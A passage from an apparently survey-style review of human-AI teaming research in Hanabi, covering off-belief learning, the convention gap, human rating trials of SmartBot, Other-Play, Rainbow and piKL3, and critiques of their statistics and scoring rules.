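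The novice group was small, so the trial could have missed a moderate preference in it. The group may also have included few real beginners, because people who rated their experience a five still leaned towards calling themselves experienced. A sample with more newcomers would probably have shown a weaker overall preference for SmartBot. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a similar but uncertain trend, in which agents built from records of human play scored better with non-experts.

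#### High scores with a disliked partner

Three people scored 24 points with Other-Play, one short of a perfect score, and one of them did so twice. When asked which agent they preferred, all three gave the strongest possible answer in favor of SmartBot. A fourth player, who had the highest total score across both agents, also strongly preferred SmartBot.

| Participant | Experience, out of 7 | First partner | Three-game total with Other-Play | Three-game total with SmartBot |
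|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 7 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 6 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 |
| 2 | 7 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 |

Participant 20 earned twice as many points with Other-Play as with SmartBot but preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. Practice doesn't explain the gap in scores, because three of these four people played with SmartBot second, when they had more experience with the game interface and should have done better.

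These four cases were selected, but the score also predicted opinion poorly in the full sample. Ratings of how well the team was playing and how well the game had gone each correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), sharing about 8% of their variation with it. Ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

### Why experienced players disliked Other-Play

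One player complained after Other-Play failed to act on several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Ignoring a hint is damaging in Hanabi because the team has used one of its few hint tokens and the person who gave the hint can't explain what they meant.

The agent may have understood colour hints differently from its human partners. Experienced players often name a colour to tell their partner to play a card. An Other-Play agent that uses colour hints to mean "save this card" will probably read them that way too, and keep a card that the person wanted it to play. The person can also play a card that the agent wanted them to keep. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Hu and colleagues described these colour hints in an agent without the prediction task, and the agent in the trial had that task. Siu and colleagues did not publish an analysis of how often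 this happened.

#### Broken expectations

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts suffer more with the agent because of how they make decisions. The psychologist Gary Klein theorised that experts facing uncertainty recognise a familiar kind of situation and do what usually works, which saves them much of the effort of deciding. An unpredictable partner makes that knowledge unreliable, while novices have fewer expectations for the agent to break.

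As further evidence, the researchers note that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot games but not in Other-Play games. This is weak support because the difference between the two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) could easily be due to chance. The ratings are much better evidence that experience changed how people felt about the agents.

A later study shows how much experienced players rely on the implied meaning of hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each played card was to fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared this with what happened:

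Convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

If the literal information implies that 40% of a set of plays will fail, but only 15% do, the gap is 25 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many fairly shuffled games, the gap is zero if the partner's choice of moves conveys only its literal content and the player uses only what has happened in the game. A positive gap therefore means the partner's choices carried extra information.

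In 425 games from an online site, the gap for people was 26 points. Their plays failed 5.3% of the time, but 15.6% would have failed if they had always played the card that looked safest on literal information alone. Players on this site have access to a published system of conventions, so they probably rely on implied meanings more than casual players do.

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three rule-based agents. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with an average literal chance of failure of 38% to 41%. But they failed on only 14% of plays with the best agent and on 34% with an agent that didn't choose its hints by reasoning about intentions. People seem to have kept looking for hidden meaning in that agent's hints even though there was much less of it. Two people supplied more than half of these plays, but the difference also appeared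 between the same person's games with different agents.

None of the three was SmartBot or the Other-Play agent, so this is indirect evidence about the 2021 trial. It does show why an unfamiliar signalling system could be a particular problem for experienced players. They are used to playing cards that would be too risky to play without the implied meaning, and if they misread that meaning, the team loses a life.

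#### Giving up

Some players stopped trying to cooperate. One said of working with Other-Play, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Siu and colleagues report that people who found the agent undemanding had often become frustrated and given up on teaming with it. The even split on mental workload therefore doesn't mean the agents were equally easy to play with, because a person who has stopped interpreting the agent's hints has less to think about.

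In the laboratory's article, Jaime Peña, one of the researchers, recalled a participant who got a headache from the stress of the agent's bad play. Another participant thought the rule-based agent was "dumb but workable", while Other-Play seemed to know the rules but not how to play as part of a team. According to the article, self-rated experts gave up on Other-Play more often.

Giving up also makes the scores harder to compare. If experts stopped giving careful hints because they disliked Other-Play, the agent might have scored higher with more patient partners. Three people reached 24 points with it, so strong play was possible. But an agent that exhausts its partners' patience will do worse in practice than its ability suggests.

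The researchers proposed filtering out obvious mistakes and, during training, imposing heavier penalties on moves that damage trust. Ross Allen, another member of the team, expected people to trust the agent more if it could explain a strange move after the game. The Overcooked trials give some reason to doubt this, since people enjoyed the game little more when they could see an agent's settings, and seeing its decision tree did little to improve their scores. Explaining one puzzling hint might still help more in Hanabi, where players have to guess what each move means.

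### One agent of each kind

The 2021 trial compared one rule-based agent with one learned agent. The two also gave different hints, took different risks and made different mistakes. A trial with another learned agent, or even with an Other-Play agent from a different training run, might have turned out differently. The trial therefore does not establish that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones in general, although later researchers, including Fukushima and colleagues, sometimes describe it that way.

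Three games also give a person little time to learn what an unfamiliar partner means by a colour hint, particularly if that person normally agrees on the meanings of hints in advance. Scores improved as people played more, but the trial was too short to show whether opinions of Other-Play would have recovered once people got used to how it played.

In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people, who rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. Some of the best-rated agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, using a method called off-belief learning that discourages private signals.

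## Which features of a Hanabi agent predict how people rate it

The 2025 trial tested eight agents, some of which used off-belief learning, a method that works quite differently from Other-Play. The trial therefore helps show whether people dislike learned agents in general or only those with habits like Other-Play's. It also gives some evidence on whether measurements taken before anyone plays with an agent can predict how people will rate it.

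### Off-belief learning

When a Hanabi player names green, their partner learns which of their own cards are green. The partner may also infer that a green card is playable, but only if both players use colour hints to signal this. Hu, Lerer and colleagues call the literal part of a hint grounded information in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Their method first trains an agent that relies only on grounded information, then adds inferences about the partner's intentions one step at a time.

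#### The first level

The agent interprets past moves as if both players had followed a fixed starting policy, π₀, but plans as if both will follow the policy it is learning, π₁.

Let h be everything a player has seen, and let w be one possible full state of the game, including the player's own hidden cards. The agent's belief about w is

B₀(w | h) = P(w | h, if all past moves came from π₀)

The value of an action a is then an average over the possible states:

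Q(a | h) = Σ_w B₀(w | h) × (expected points if the player takes a in w and both then follow π₁)

The new policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T). When T is small, it nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

For the first level, π₀ picks its moves at random. A random player is about as likely to name green when the green card is playable as when it isn't, so a partner learns almost nothing from the hint beyond the colour. (The hint reveals slightly more because it must point out at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand.) The agent still has a reason to give useful hints, because it expects competent play in future and its partner can act on knowing that a card is green.

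Hu and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to name it. Alice can signal with a lamp, give up five of the team's points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game to gain one point. If Bob names the animal, the team gains ten points if he is right and loses ten if he is wrong. He can instead end the game to gain half a point.

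- Self-play agents used the lamp. Some learned that "on" meant dog and others that it meant cat, so pairs from different training runs scored ten about half the time and minus ten the rest.
- Agents that expected a random partner in the future as well as the past ended the game for one point, since there is no use in showing the animal to someone who will guess at random.
- First-level off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored five with every partner.

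#### Why separate runs agree

Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and any T above zero, only one π₁ is possible. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Nothing follows the last move, so its value depends only on the rules and on the belief B₀, which π₀ fixes. Once the last move is settled, each action at the move before it also has only one possible value, and so on back to the start. Self-play doesn't have fixed beliefs to work from, because what a hint means depends on how the partner uses hints, and the partner is learning that at the same time.

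The proof requires players to take turns. If two players pull levers at once, neither has a past move to interpret, and off-belief learning, like self-play, can settle on any of the equally good levers. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to Overcooked, because its chefs act simultaneously. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as a sequence in which the second player can't see the first move, but the choice of order may change the resulting policy.

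In Hanabi, the calculation is too large to do exactly, so the researchers train a neural network to guess a player's hidden hand, assuming past moves came from π₀. During training, the program draws a possible hand from this network, simulates the partner's reply and learns from the simulated points. Because of these approximations, separate runs produce nearly, but not exactly, the same results.

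#### The higher levels

At the second level, the first-level policy becomes the new π₀. The agent now interprets past moves as if they came from a partner who shares useful facts and acts sensibly on grounded information. It still assumes that future moves will follow its own, more advanced policy.

Suppose a player's green card has a 30% chance of being playable, based on the visible cards. After a green hint, a first-level agent still puts the chance at 30%. But if a first-level partner names green three times as often when the card is playable as when it isn't, a second-level agent raises the chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. A third-level agent interprets moves as second-level play, and so on. These inferences are also conventions, but each follows from the level below rather than arising by accident in training.

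The table shows average scores over five training runs per method, with lost games counting as zero. The last column shows scores with a model trained to imitate people from online games. In K-level reasoning, the older approach, an agent expects its partner to play one level below it in both past and future turns.

| Agent | With its own copy | With other runs of the same method | With the imitation of people |
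|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| K-level reasoning | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 16.5 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Almost 21 points is a high score for a team with no conventions. Other-Play scored higher than the first level when each was paired with a copy of itself, but five points lower when each was paired with the agent that imitates people. Most of the improvement with that agent came by the second level, and the next two levels together added less than a point.

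Whether the higher levels scored better depended on the partner. Other-Play agents consistently settled on number hints to tell a partner to play a card. The off-belief score with one of these agents fell from 16.0 at level 2 to 14.5 at level 4, but it rose from 18.7 to 21.8 with an agent that the researchers had encouraged to use colours. Other-Play's preference for numbers also fits the suggestion that it misread experienced players' colour hints in 2021.

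#### Why people should find it easier to follow

A person doesn't need to know any special conventions to play with a first-level agent. The agent interprets hints literally, and the person can usually see the reason for its moves. More than 60% of the cards it played had a known colour and number. For another 28%, only the number was known, but Hu and colleagues inspected these plays and found that the cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

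Purely literal play would frustrate experienced players, though, because they expect a partner to understand why a hint was given. The higher levels come closer to doing this. The table gives the convention gap that Fukushima and colleagues measured at each level. For pairs of people, the gap is about 26 percentage points.

| Off-belief level | Failure rate implied by literal information | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
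|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

From the second level on, the agents played cards that looked riskier on paper but lost fewer of them. A similar gap means only that people and agents rely on implied meaning to a similar extent, not that they draw the same inferences. Hu and colleagues do report one closer resemblance, in how much the agents knew about a card's colour and number before playing it. On that measure, the fourth level was the most similar to their imitation of people.

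A mismatch in level can still lead to failed plays. When Fukushima and colleagues paired a first-level agent with a fifth-level one, the first-level agent's plays overall failed about as often as the literal information implied. But the 4% of its plays that no hint had pointed to failed almost 20 percentage points more often than implied. A person who takes hints literally might make similar mistakes with an advanced agent. Off-belief agents also can't agree on a new convention with a person during a game. Hu and colleagues note that people discard in ways their partners can easily predict, and that the method doesn't reproduce this.

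### The trial with eight agents

In their 2025 trial, Siu and colleagues tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people. The agents included off-belief agents, SmartBot, Other-Play and an agent that moved at random. Each participant played with two agents, so about 60 people played with each one.

The main outcome was a teamwork rating, the sum of a participant's answers about the partner's teamwork, trustworthiness and predictability and about how well the two understood each other. Summing makes the rating less sensitive to the wording of any one question, but two agents can get the same total for different reasons. For example, one may be predictable and the other good at reading hints.

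The off-belief agents were among the best rated, which shows that people can like a learned agent as much as a rule-based one. The 2021 results had left that in doubt. Self-play, Other-Play and off-belief learning all use reinforcement learning, but the resulting agents treat hints very differently, so "learned" is too broad a category to predict how people rate an agent.

#### What correlated with the ratings

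Before the trial, Siu and colleagues measured the agents in games without people, using measures based on scores, information theory and game theory. They then compared these measures, and the scores of the mixed teams, with the teamwork ratings. The table leaves out the random agent because it differs so much from the others that it could dominate a correlation. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of variation that the measure and the rating have in common.

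| Measure | Correlation with the teamwork rating | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of the agent's actions | 0.30 | 9% |
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.20 | 4% |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 | 4% |
| Cross-play score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) | Less than 1% |

As in 2021, an agent's game score was a poor predictor of how people rated it. Its cross-play score with unrelated agents was an even worse predictor, although researchers routinely use cross-play to judge whether an agent is ready to work with unfamiliar partners.

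The link between action diversity and ratings is the hardest to explain. An agent that mixes hints, plays and discards may seem more responsive than one that keeps doing the same thing. Variety alone can't be enough, though, because an agent that plays at random varies its moves a lot and is a bad partner. Diversity may help only among agents that already play sensibly, or it may be a by-product of something else that people like.

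#### Seven agents are a small sample

The trial had many participants but few agents. About 60 people played with each agent, and a measurement such as action diversity has one value per agent. Without the random agent, there are only seven distinct values, and more participants would not add any.

The 241 participants formed 482 pairings with agents, about 420 of them with agents other than the random one. If these were 420 independent observations, any correlation stronger than about 0.10 would be significant. But if each of the seven agents is represented by its average rating, those averages would have to correlate with a measure at more than 0.75 to pass the same test. Another thousand participants would make each average more precise but wouldn't add to the number of agents being compared.

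The difference between the correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 is weak evidence that people care more about varied moves than about points. A measure with one value per agent can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently. If differences between agents accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings, for example, no such measure could correlate with ratings above √0.10, or about 0.32. The mixed team's score doesn't have this limit, because it varies from person to person.

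With so few agents, competing explanations are also hard to separate. If the off-belief agents happened to make the most varied moves, diversity would predict good ratings even if people were responding to the agents' plain hints. Siu and colleagues warn of multicollinearity, where the measures rise and fall together, and of floor effects, where values bunch at the bottom of a scale. A better test would change one feature of one agent and keep everything else the same.

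### Dominated actions and distrust

A dominated action is worse than another available move whatever the partner does. Attig and colleagues describe dominated actions in Hanabi as moves that lose playable cards or lives. For example, an agent might play a card that hints have shown to be useless, or discard a card it knows it could play for a point.

An agent probably damages a person's trust when it discards a card it has enough information to play. A strange hint might belong to a convention the person doesn't know, but no convention makes it sensible to throw away a certain point. The mistake is also unusually easy to see, because the person can see the agent's hand and knows every hint it has received. When an agent instead keeps a playable card because it misunderstood a hint, the person may wonder whether the hint was at fault.

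The button for marking questionable moves is better for studying the effect of single moves than a rating at the end of the game, which people may base on the final score or the last few turns. But people press the button only for moves they recognise as odd. A newcomer may overlook a wasted card, and an expert may object to a hint that would have made sense under another convention.

#### What the nine-point estimate means

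In Siu and colleagues' analysis, each increase of one percentage point in bad discards (discards of known playable cards) is associated with a fall of about nine points in the teamwork rating. The non-random agents made such discards only 0% to 0.5% of the time, so a full point is twice their whole range. Within that range, the estimate implies a difference of at most about four and a half points, and the trial can't show whether the relationship stays linear beyond it.

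Such discards were also rare enough that many participants may never have seen one. A two-player game has at most 89 turns, made up of the 40 plays and discards that empty the deck, 47 hints given before then (eight from the starting tokens and 39 from tokens recovered by discarding), and one last turn for each player. The agent takes at most 45 of those turns, or 180 over the four games each person played with it. At a rate of 0.5%, that is fewer than one bad discard per person on average.

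A single glaring discard mistake could lower a player's opinion of an agent, but players who saw none can't have lowered their ratings for that reason. The discard rate may therefore partly reflect the same agents' other faults, such as acting too cautiously or misreading hints. To test whether the discards themselves cause distrust, researchers could have people play with the same agent with and without a rule that blocks such discards.

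### Why SmartBot and Other-Play came out level

Participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues present this as support for their 2021 study, but it matches only part of that study's findings. In 2021, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot.

The players' experience is a likely reason for the change. The preference in 2021 came mainly from people who knew Hanabi well, who made up about two thirds of that sample. In the 2025 trial, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with the game at four or more. If most of the participants had no firm idea of what a colour hint should mean, Other-Play would have violated fewer of their expectations.

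The study design may also have contributed. In 2021, everyone played with both agents and then chose between them, and those direct choices were more one-sided than the ratings after each game. The eight agents in the 2025 trial make 28 possible pairs, so only about nine people would have played with both SmartBot and Other-Play. That trial therefore didn't repeat the earlier comparison, and it can't show that experienced players had come to accept Other-Play. Splitting the 2025 ratings by experience would test this more directly, although each agent would have only about 23 of the more experienced raters.

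### Hints that people can act on

The measures in the table above don't show whether an agent's hints help a person decide what to do next. Fukushima and colleagues examined this in the older games between people and three rule-based agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about how the person would interpret them. The third, Outer, aimed to give as much information as possible.

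| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilities a hint ruled out across the whole hand | 36.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Share of the cards pointed out that were playable | 57.4% | 59.3% | 43.5% |
| Failure rate when the person played a card straight after a hint | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Outer's hints gave the most literal information, but people who played a card right after one failed about four times as often, probably because they took the hint as a suggestion to play. A true and informative hint can still mislead a person who assumes the agent had a reason for giving it.

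People also kept habits from playing with other people that didn't suit these agents. In pairs of people, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22% of the time when played, although the literal information implied a 69% failure rate. With the three agents, such cards failed 84% of the time, compared with an implied 72%. People may have assumed that a card was safe because the agent hadn't warned them about it, but the agents had no rule for giving such warnings.

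These games have no teamwork ratings, so they can't show that people liked Full and Intentional better. They do suggest that researchers could add the share of hints that point to playable cards to the next comparison. This measure is easy to calculate without people, and it is closer to what a player experiences than the overall diversity of an agent's moves.

### Ratings with a human partner for comparison

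Comparing agents with each other does not show how far they fall short of a person. In *More than Task Performance*, Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) argued that the score alone is not enough to judge an AI teammate, and ran a pilot study with Hanabi. The later study with 94 students used a larger sample and refined questionnaires, with separate versions for human and agent partners.

Attig and colleagues' rule-based agent, Piers, uses rules that came from human play. Their learned agent, Rainbow, used the same algorithm as the Rainbow agents that Bard and colleagues trained in self-play, but it trained with Piers, so it was in effect a best response to a single rule-based partner. Attig and colleagues expected people to rate Rainbow lowest, partly because its play was harder to interpret and partly because Siu and colleagues had linked dominated actions to poor ratings.

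#### Two scales

People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate their partner's abilities. The 14 items in its final version come from a theory of what makes someone a good partner in a joint activity, such as being dependable, showing their intentions and responding to guidance. One item is about whether the person felt that the agent "was able to incorporate information I shared".

The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items and measures whether the two felt like a team. Three items concern the team as a whole, three the participant's own contribution and three the partner's. Both scales run from 1 to 6, so 3.5 is neutral.

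| Average rating | Another person | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Items about the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Items about one's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Items about the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Participants rated Piers nearly as highly as a human partner. The difference in perceived cooperativity was significant (p = .021) but small, and the difference in teaming perception fell just short of significance. Rainbow scored more than a standard deviation below both on each scale.

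People rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. These ratings make up a third of the items in the overall teaming score, so Rainbow's overall score is higher than its score on the other items. With Rainbow, people who rated their own contribution higher tended to rate the agent as less competent (a correlation of −0.36). Attig and colleagues suspect that the contribution items partly measure a general tendency to see oneself as cooperative. Hanabi also gives players little choice about whether to contribute.

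#### What Rainbow lacked

The individual items are more useful to a designer than the totals. The two agents differed most in dependability, where Piers averaged 4.0 and Rainbow 2.1. Rainbow also scored 1.7 points lower on using information the person had shared, pointing out what mattered most, and trying to solve problems. People rated Piers and a human partner equally predictable, at 3.7, but rated the human better at noticing difficulties, by 4.2 to 3.4.

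The researchers dropped one item from the scale, which asked whether the partner had realised that the two were taking different approaches. People felt unsure how to answer it, which makes sense in a game where the only messages are hints. But the item concerned a problem close to the one that experienced players had with Other-Play, so a questionnaire may be a poor way to find out whether an agent has noticed a clash of conventions.

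#### What the missing scores leave open

Attig and colleagues report the ratings but no Hanabi scores, so it isn't clear how much of Rainbow's poor ratings came from its style and how much from losing. Agents that train with a single partner often make more mistakes and lose more games when they play with someone else. Perceived cooperativity also correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84, depending on the partner). Someone who has just lost two games may mark a partner down on every item, including those about communication. The researchers say future work should link the scales to task performance and error rates.

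The study therefore can't count as another case of people disliking an agent that scores well. It also doesn't contradict the good ratings of the off-belief agents, because Rainbow had learned the habits of one partner, while off-belief learning is designed to keep an agent from depending on such habits. No one has yet compared an off-belief agent with a human partner in the same way, so we don't know whether the best-rated learned agents come as close to a person as Piers did.

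## Hanabi agents built from records of human play

Hanabi websites hold records of hundreds of thousands of games between people, and an agent can learn people's habits directly from those records, whereas off-belief agents learn without any human games. The usual method, which Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked, is to clone the human players and then train a best response to the clone (BR-BC). Researchers have far more human data for Hanabi than for Overcooked, but a clone's errors can also do more harm in Hanabi, because a misread hint can lose the team a life.

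### A clone of online players

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a team mostly at Meta AI used about 240,000 two-player games from the online site Board Game Arena. The team did not filter out bad games, and the average score was 15.9. They trained a neural network on these games to predict each player's next move from the game so far.

This clone correctly predicted 63.6% of moves in 4,000 games held back for testing. That is far better than chance, since a player has up to 20 moves to choose from, and some of the misses were probably harmless because several moves are often reasonable. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.7 points, almost four more than the people it imitated, partly because the clone always makes the move it predicts is most likely, which removes many of the slips that individual players make. It still scores well below strong human pairs,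 so it gives an agent little practice with good partners.

The researchers' BR-BC agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone. They suspect that the score is so high partly because the agent exploits the clone's errors, which BR-BC may also do in Overcooked. A strange hint that happens to work with the clone may lead a person to play the wrong card or decide that the partner makes no sense. The high score alone doesn't prove that the agent exploits errors, because a skilled agent would also improve on 19.7 by playing well.

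### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found the same weakness in programs trained to imitate chess and Go players. A chess program trained to imitate fairly strong players was rated hundreds of points below them. A network that only predicts the next move lacks the lookahead that strong players use.

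Adding ordinary search makes a program stronger but can lead it to moves that people find strange. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed piKL, which searches for good moves but penalises departures from human play. For a policy π and a model of human play τ, it maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected score. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on moves that τ considers unlikely. If Q(h, a) is the score that search predicts for move a after the player has seen h, the best trade-off gives each move a probability

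P(a) ∝ τ(a | h) × exp(Q(h, a) / λ)

The weight λ sets how closely the player follows the human model. Suppose that model gives one move a probability of 80% and another 20%, but the second has an expected score half a point higher according to search. The second move's probability rises to 21% with λ = 10, 29% with λ = 1, and 97% with λ = 0.1.

Jacob and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable move works better in cooperative games. The agent then chooses the less common move in the example only if search predicts an advantage of more than λ log 4, or about 1.4λ points.

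Adding some search can make a model better at predicting human moves. In chess, it raised accuracy at predicting strong players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and in Go from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the model with search beat the imitation model in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. If λ is too small, however, its predictions become worse than the imitation model's.

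### How piKL3 works

The Hanabi team called their agent piKL3 because they used this idea three times: to build a better model of people, to train a partner for that model, and to check the partner's moves during a game.

#### Modelling stronger players

The researchers first had the clone play with search. Before each move, a second network generates possible hands for the player, whose own cards are hidden. The program then tries every legal move with many of these hands, has the clone finish each game for both players, and averages the final scores for each move. The formula above combines those averages with the probabilities the clone assigns to the moves.

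Each player draws a λ close to 1, 2, 5 or 10, so some players follow human habit more closely than others. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a new network to imitate them. This network receives λ as an input, so it can play at several strengths. Two copies playing together averaged 21.8 points at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1.

The researchers describe these settings as different levels of human skill, but even the weakest scores two points higher than the original clone and six points higher than the average game on Board Game Arena. The model therefore covers good and very good players, but not beginners.

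#### Training a best response with a penalty

The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the new human model as partner, apart from one term. After each move, the agent updates its estimate of the points still to come:

Q(hₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γ Q(hₜ₊₁, a′), where a′ maximises Q(hₜ₊₁, a) + λ log τ(a | hₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the points just earned, γ sets how much future points count, and the human model τ is the original clone. The last term penalizes moves that people rarely make, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so a move that people make half the time lowers the agent's reward by 0.07 points, and one that they make 1% of the time lowers it by 0.46. This is usually enough to discourage a strange hint with a slight advantage, but the agent will still make an unusual move if it gains a whole point. BR-BC is the same method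 with λ set to zero and the plain clone as the partner.

#### Searching during the game

A person may still lead the agent into a situation that never came up in training, where its estimates could be badly wrong. So when piKL3 plays with people, it also searches before each of its own moves, using the human model to simulate its partner. This time the search is kept close to the agent's own best-response policy, with λ set to 2. If that policy preferred one move to another by 80% to 20%, the search would switch to the second move only if its predicted score were at least about 2.8 points higher. In practice, this prevents disasters such as losing the last life and leaves most other choices unchanged.

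### The trial with 56 players

The researchers recruited 56 testers of mixed ability from Reddit, Twitter, Facebook, the Board Game Arena forum and two Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Players couldn't chat and had random usernames, and the agents paused longer before difficult decisions so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI.

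| Tester's own rating | Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

The researchers conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for unfamiliar players. It leads by 2.6 points, but the two averages have standard errors of 1.28 and 1.47. If the two sets of scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points and a two-sided p-value of about .18. The same people played with both partners, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but the lead would be significant at the usual level only if players' scores with the two partners correlated at more than 0.5.

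The trial provides almost no evidence that piKL3 is better than BR-BC. Over 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total, and 20 of those came from games with the two newcomers. BR-BC did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, possibly because piKL3's model of people starts at a higher skill level than theirs.

Expert testers scored highest with another expert, next highest with piKL3 and lowest with BR-BC. Their score with another expert was about 2.5 standard errors above their score with BR-BC and about 1.7 above their score with piKL3. Experts in online groups use a few well-known sets of conventions, so two strangers can quickly tell which one the other is following. When an expert plays with a beginner, only the expert knows these conventions, and the average score drops to 9.1 points. Many advanced players also dislike the two-player game and play mostly with people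 they know, which may have made the experts less adaptable than their experience suggests.

### Repeated games with experts

The researchers expected piKL3's advantage to show with strong players, so they ran a second trial with experts only. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and earned 60 cents per point. This time they knew which agent they were playing with.

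| | BR-BC | piKL3 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.2 | 22.2 | .097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% | .058 |

The reported p-values match one-sided tests of whether piKL3 did better. Two-sided tests using the reported standard errors give p-values of about .19 for the score and .11 for perfect games. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, but most other trials in this field report two-sided tests.

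Both calculations also treat the games as independent. Each person could play at most 20 games, so as few as 12 experts could have played all 224 valid games, and one expert who happened to play well with piKL3 could have affected many of them.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a one-point gap between agents. A lost game counts as zero, so one extra loss lowers an agent's average by about 0.2 points, and five extra losses would produce the whole gap. The researchers would have needed about 520 games per agent for an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test.

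The results fit the prediction, and piKL3 also did better than BR-BC with the expert testers in the first trial, so it is probably the better partner for strong players. It is unclear from the trials which of piKL3's three steps is responsible for its better results, because people never played with a version that left one out. The researchers report no ratings from either trial, so it is unknown whether experienced players, who had strongly disliked Other-Play, would enjoy playing with piKL3.

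### How the scoring rule changes the results

piKL3's 17.2 points can't be compared directly with the 15.75 that people averaged with Other-Play at the board game club, because the trials scored lost games differently. The Other-Play average includes the points from lost games, whereas a team in the piKL3 trials scored zero if it lost all three lives. People lost 45% of their games with Other-Play, so under the piKL3 rule their average would have been at most 13.75, even with a perfect 25 in every other game. The two trials also recruited different kinds of player, and rescoring would not correct for that.

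Fukushima and colleagues show how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same games both ways. Their human-AI games come from Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba's *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017), in which 228 people played 2,040 games with three rule-based agents called Full, Intentional and Outer.

| Players | Lost games score zero | Lost games keep their points |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
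| Two rule-based agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a rule-based agent | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Under the strict rule, which gives lost games zero points, teams of a person and an agent scored 3.5 points less than teams of two agents. When lost games kept their points, the two kinds of team scored about the same. The mixed teams lost 57% of their games, compared with 26% for the teams of two agents, so the strict rule lowered their scores far more. The agents were not the same in both rows of the table, so it is better evidence about the effect of the scoring rule than about whether people or agents make better partners.

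The rule probably also explains much of the human experts' poor result with the 56 testers. Their average and its standard error are consistent with roughly a third of the games scoring zero and the rest averaging about 22 points. For piKL3, the same calculation gives a little over a fifth of games lost and a similar average in the rest. If that is right, the experts' teams played about as well as piKL3's when they survived, but they lost all their lives more often. Both facts are useful to someone choosing a partner, but a single average hides them. Reporting the share of lost games alongside the average score would mostly solve this.

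### A shared test with hosted human proxies

The Board Game Arena dataset and the clone are not public, so other teams can't repeat the work or test their own agents with the same human model. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a common test and released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Researchers can train on these games and pair their agent with human proxies that run on the organisers' server. They have to register the experiment beforehand and get one run of 1,000 games for each number of players, so they can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies.

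#### How the organisers built the proxies

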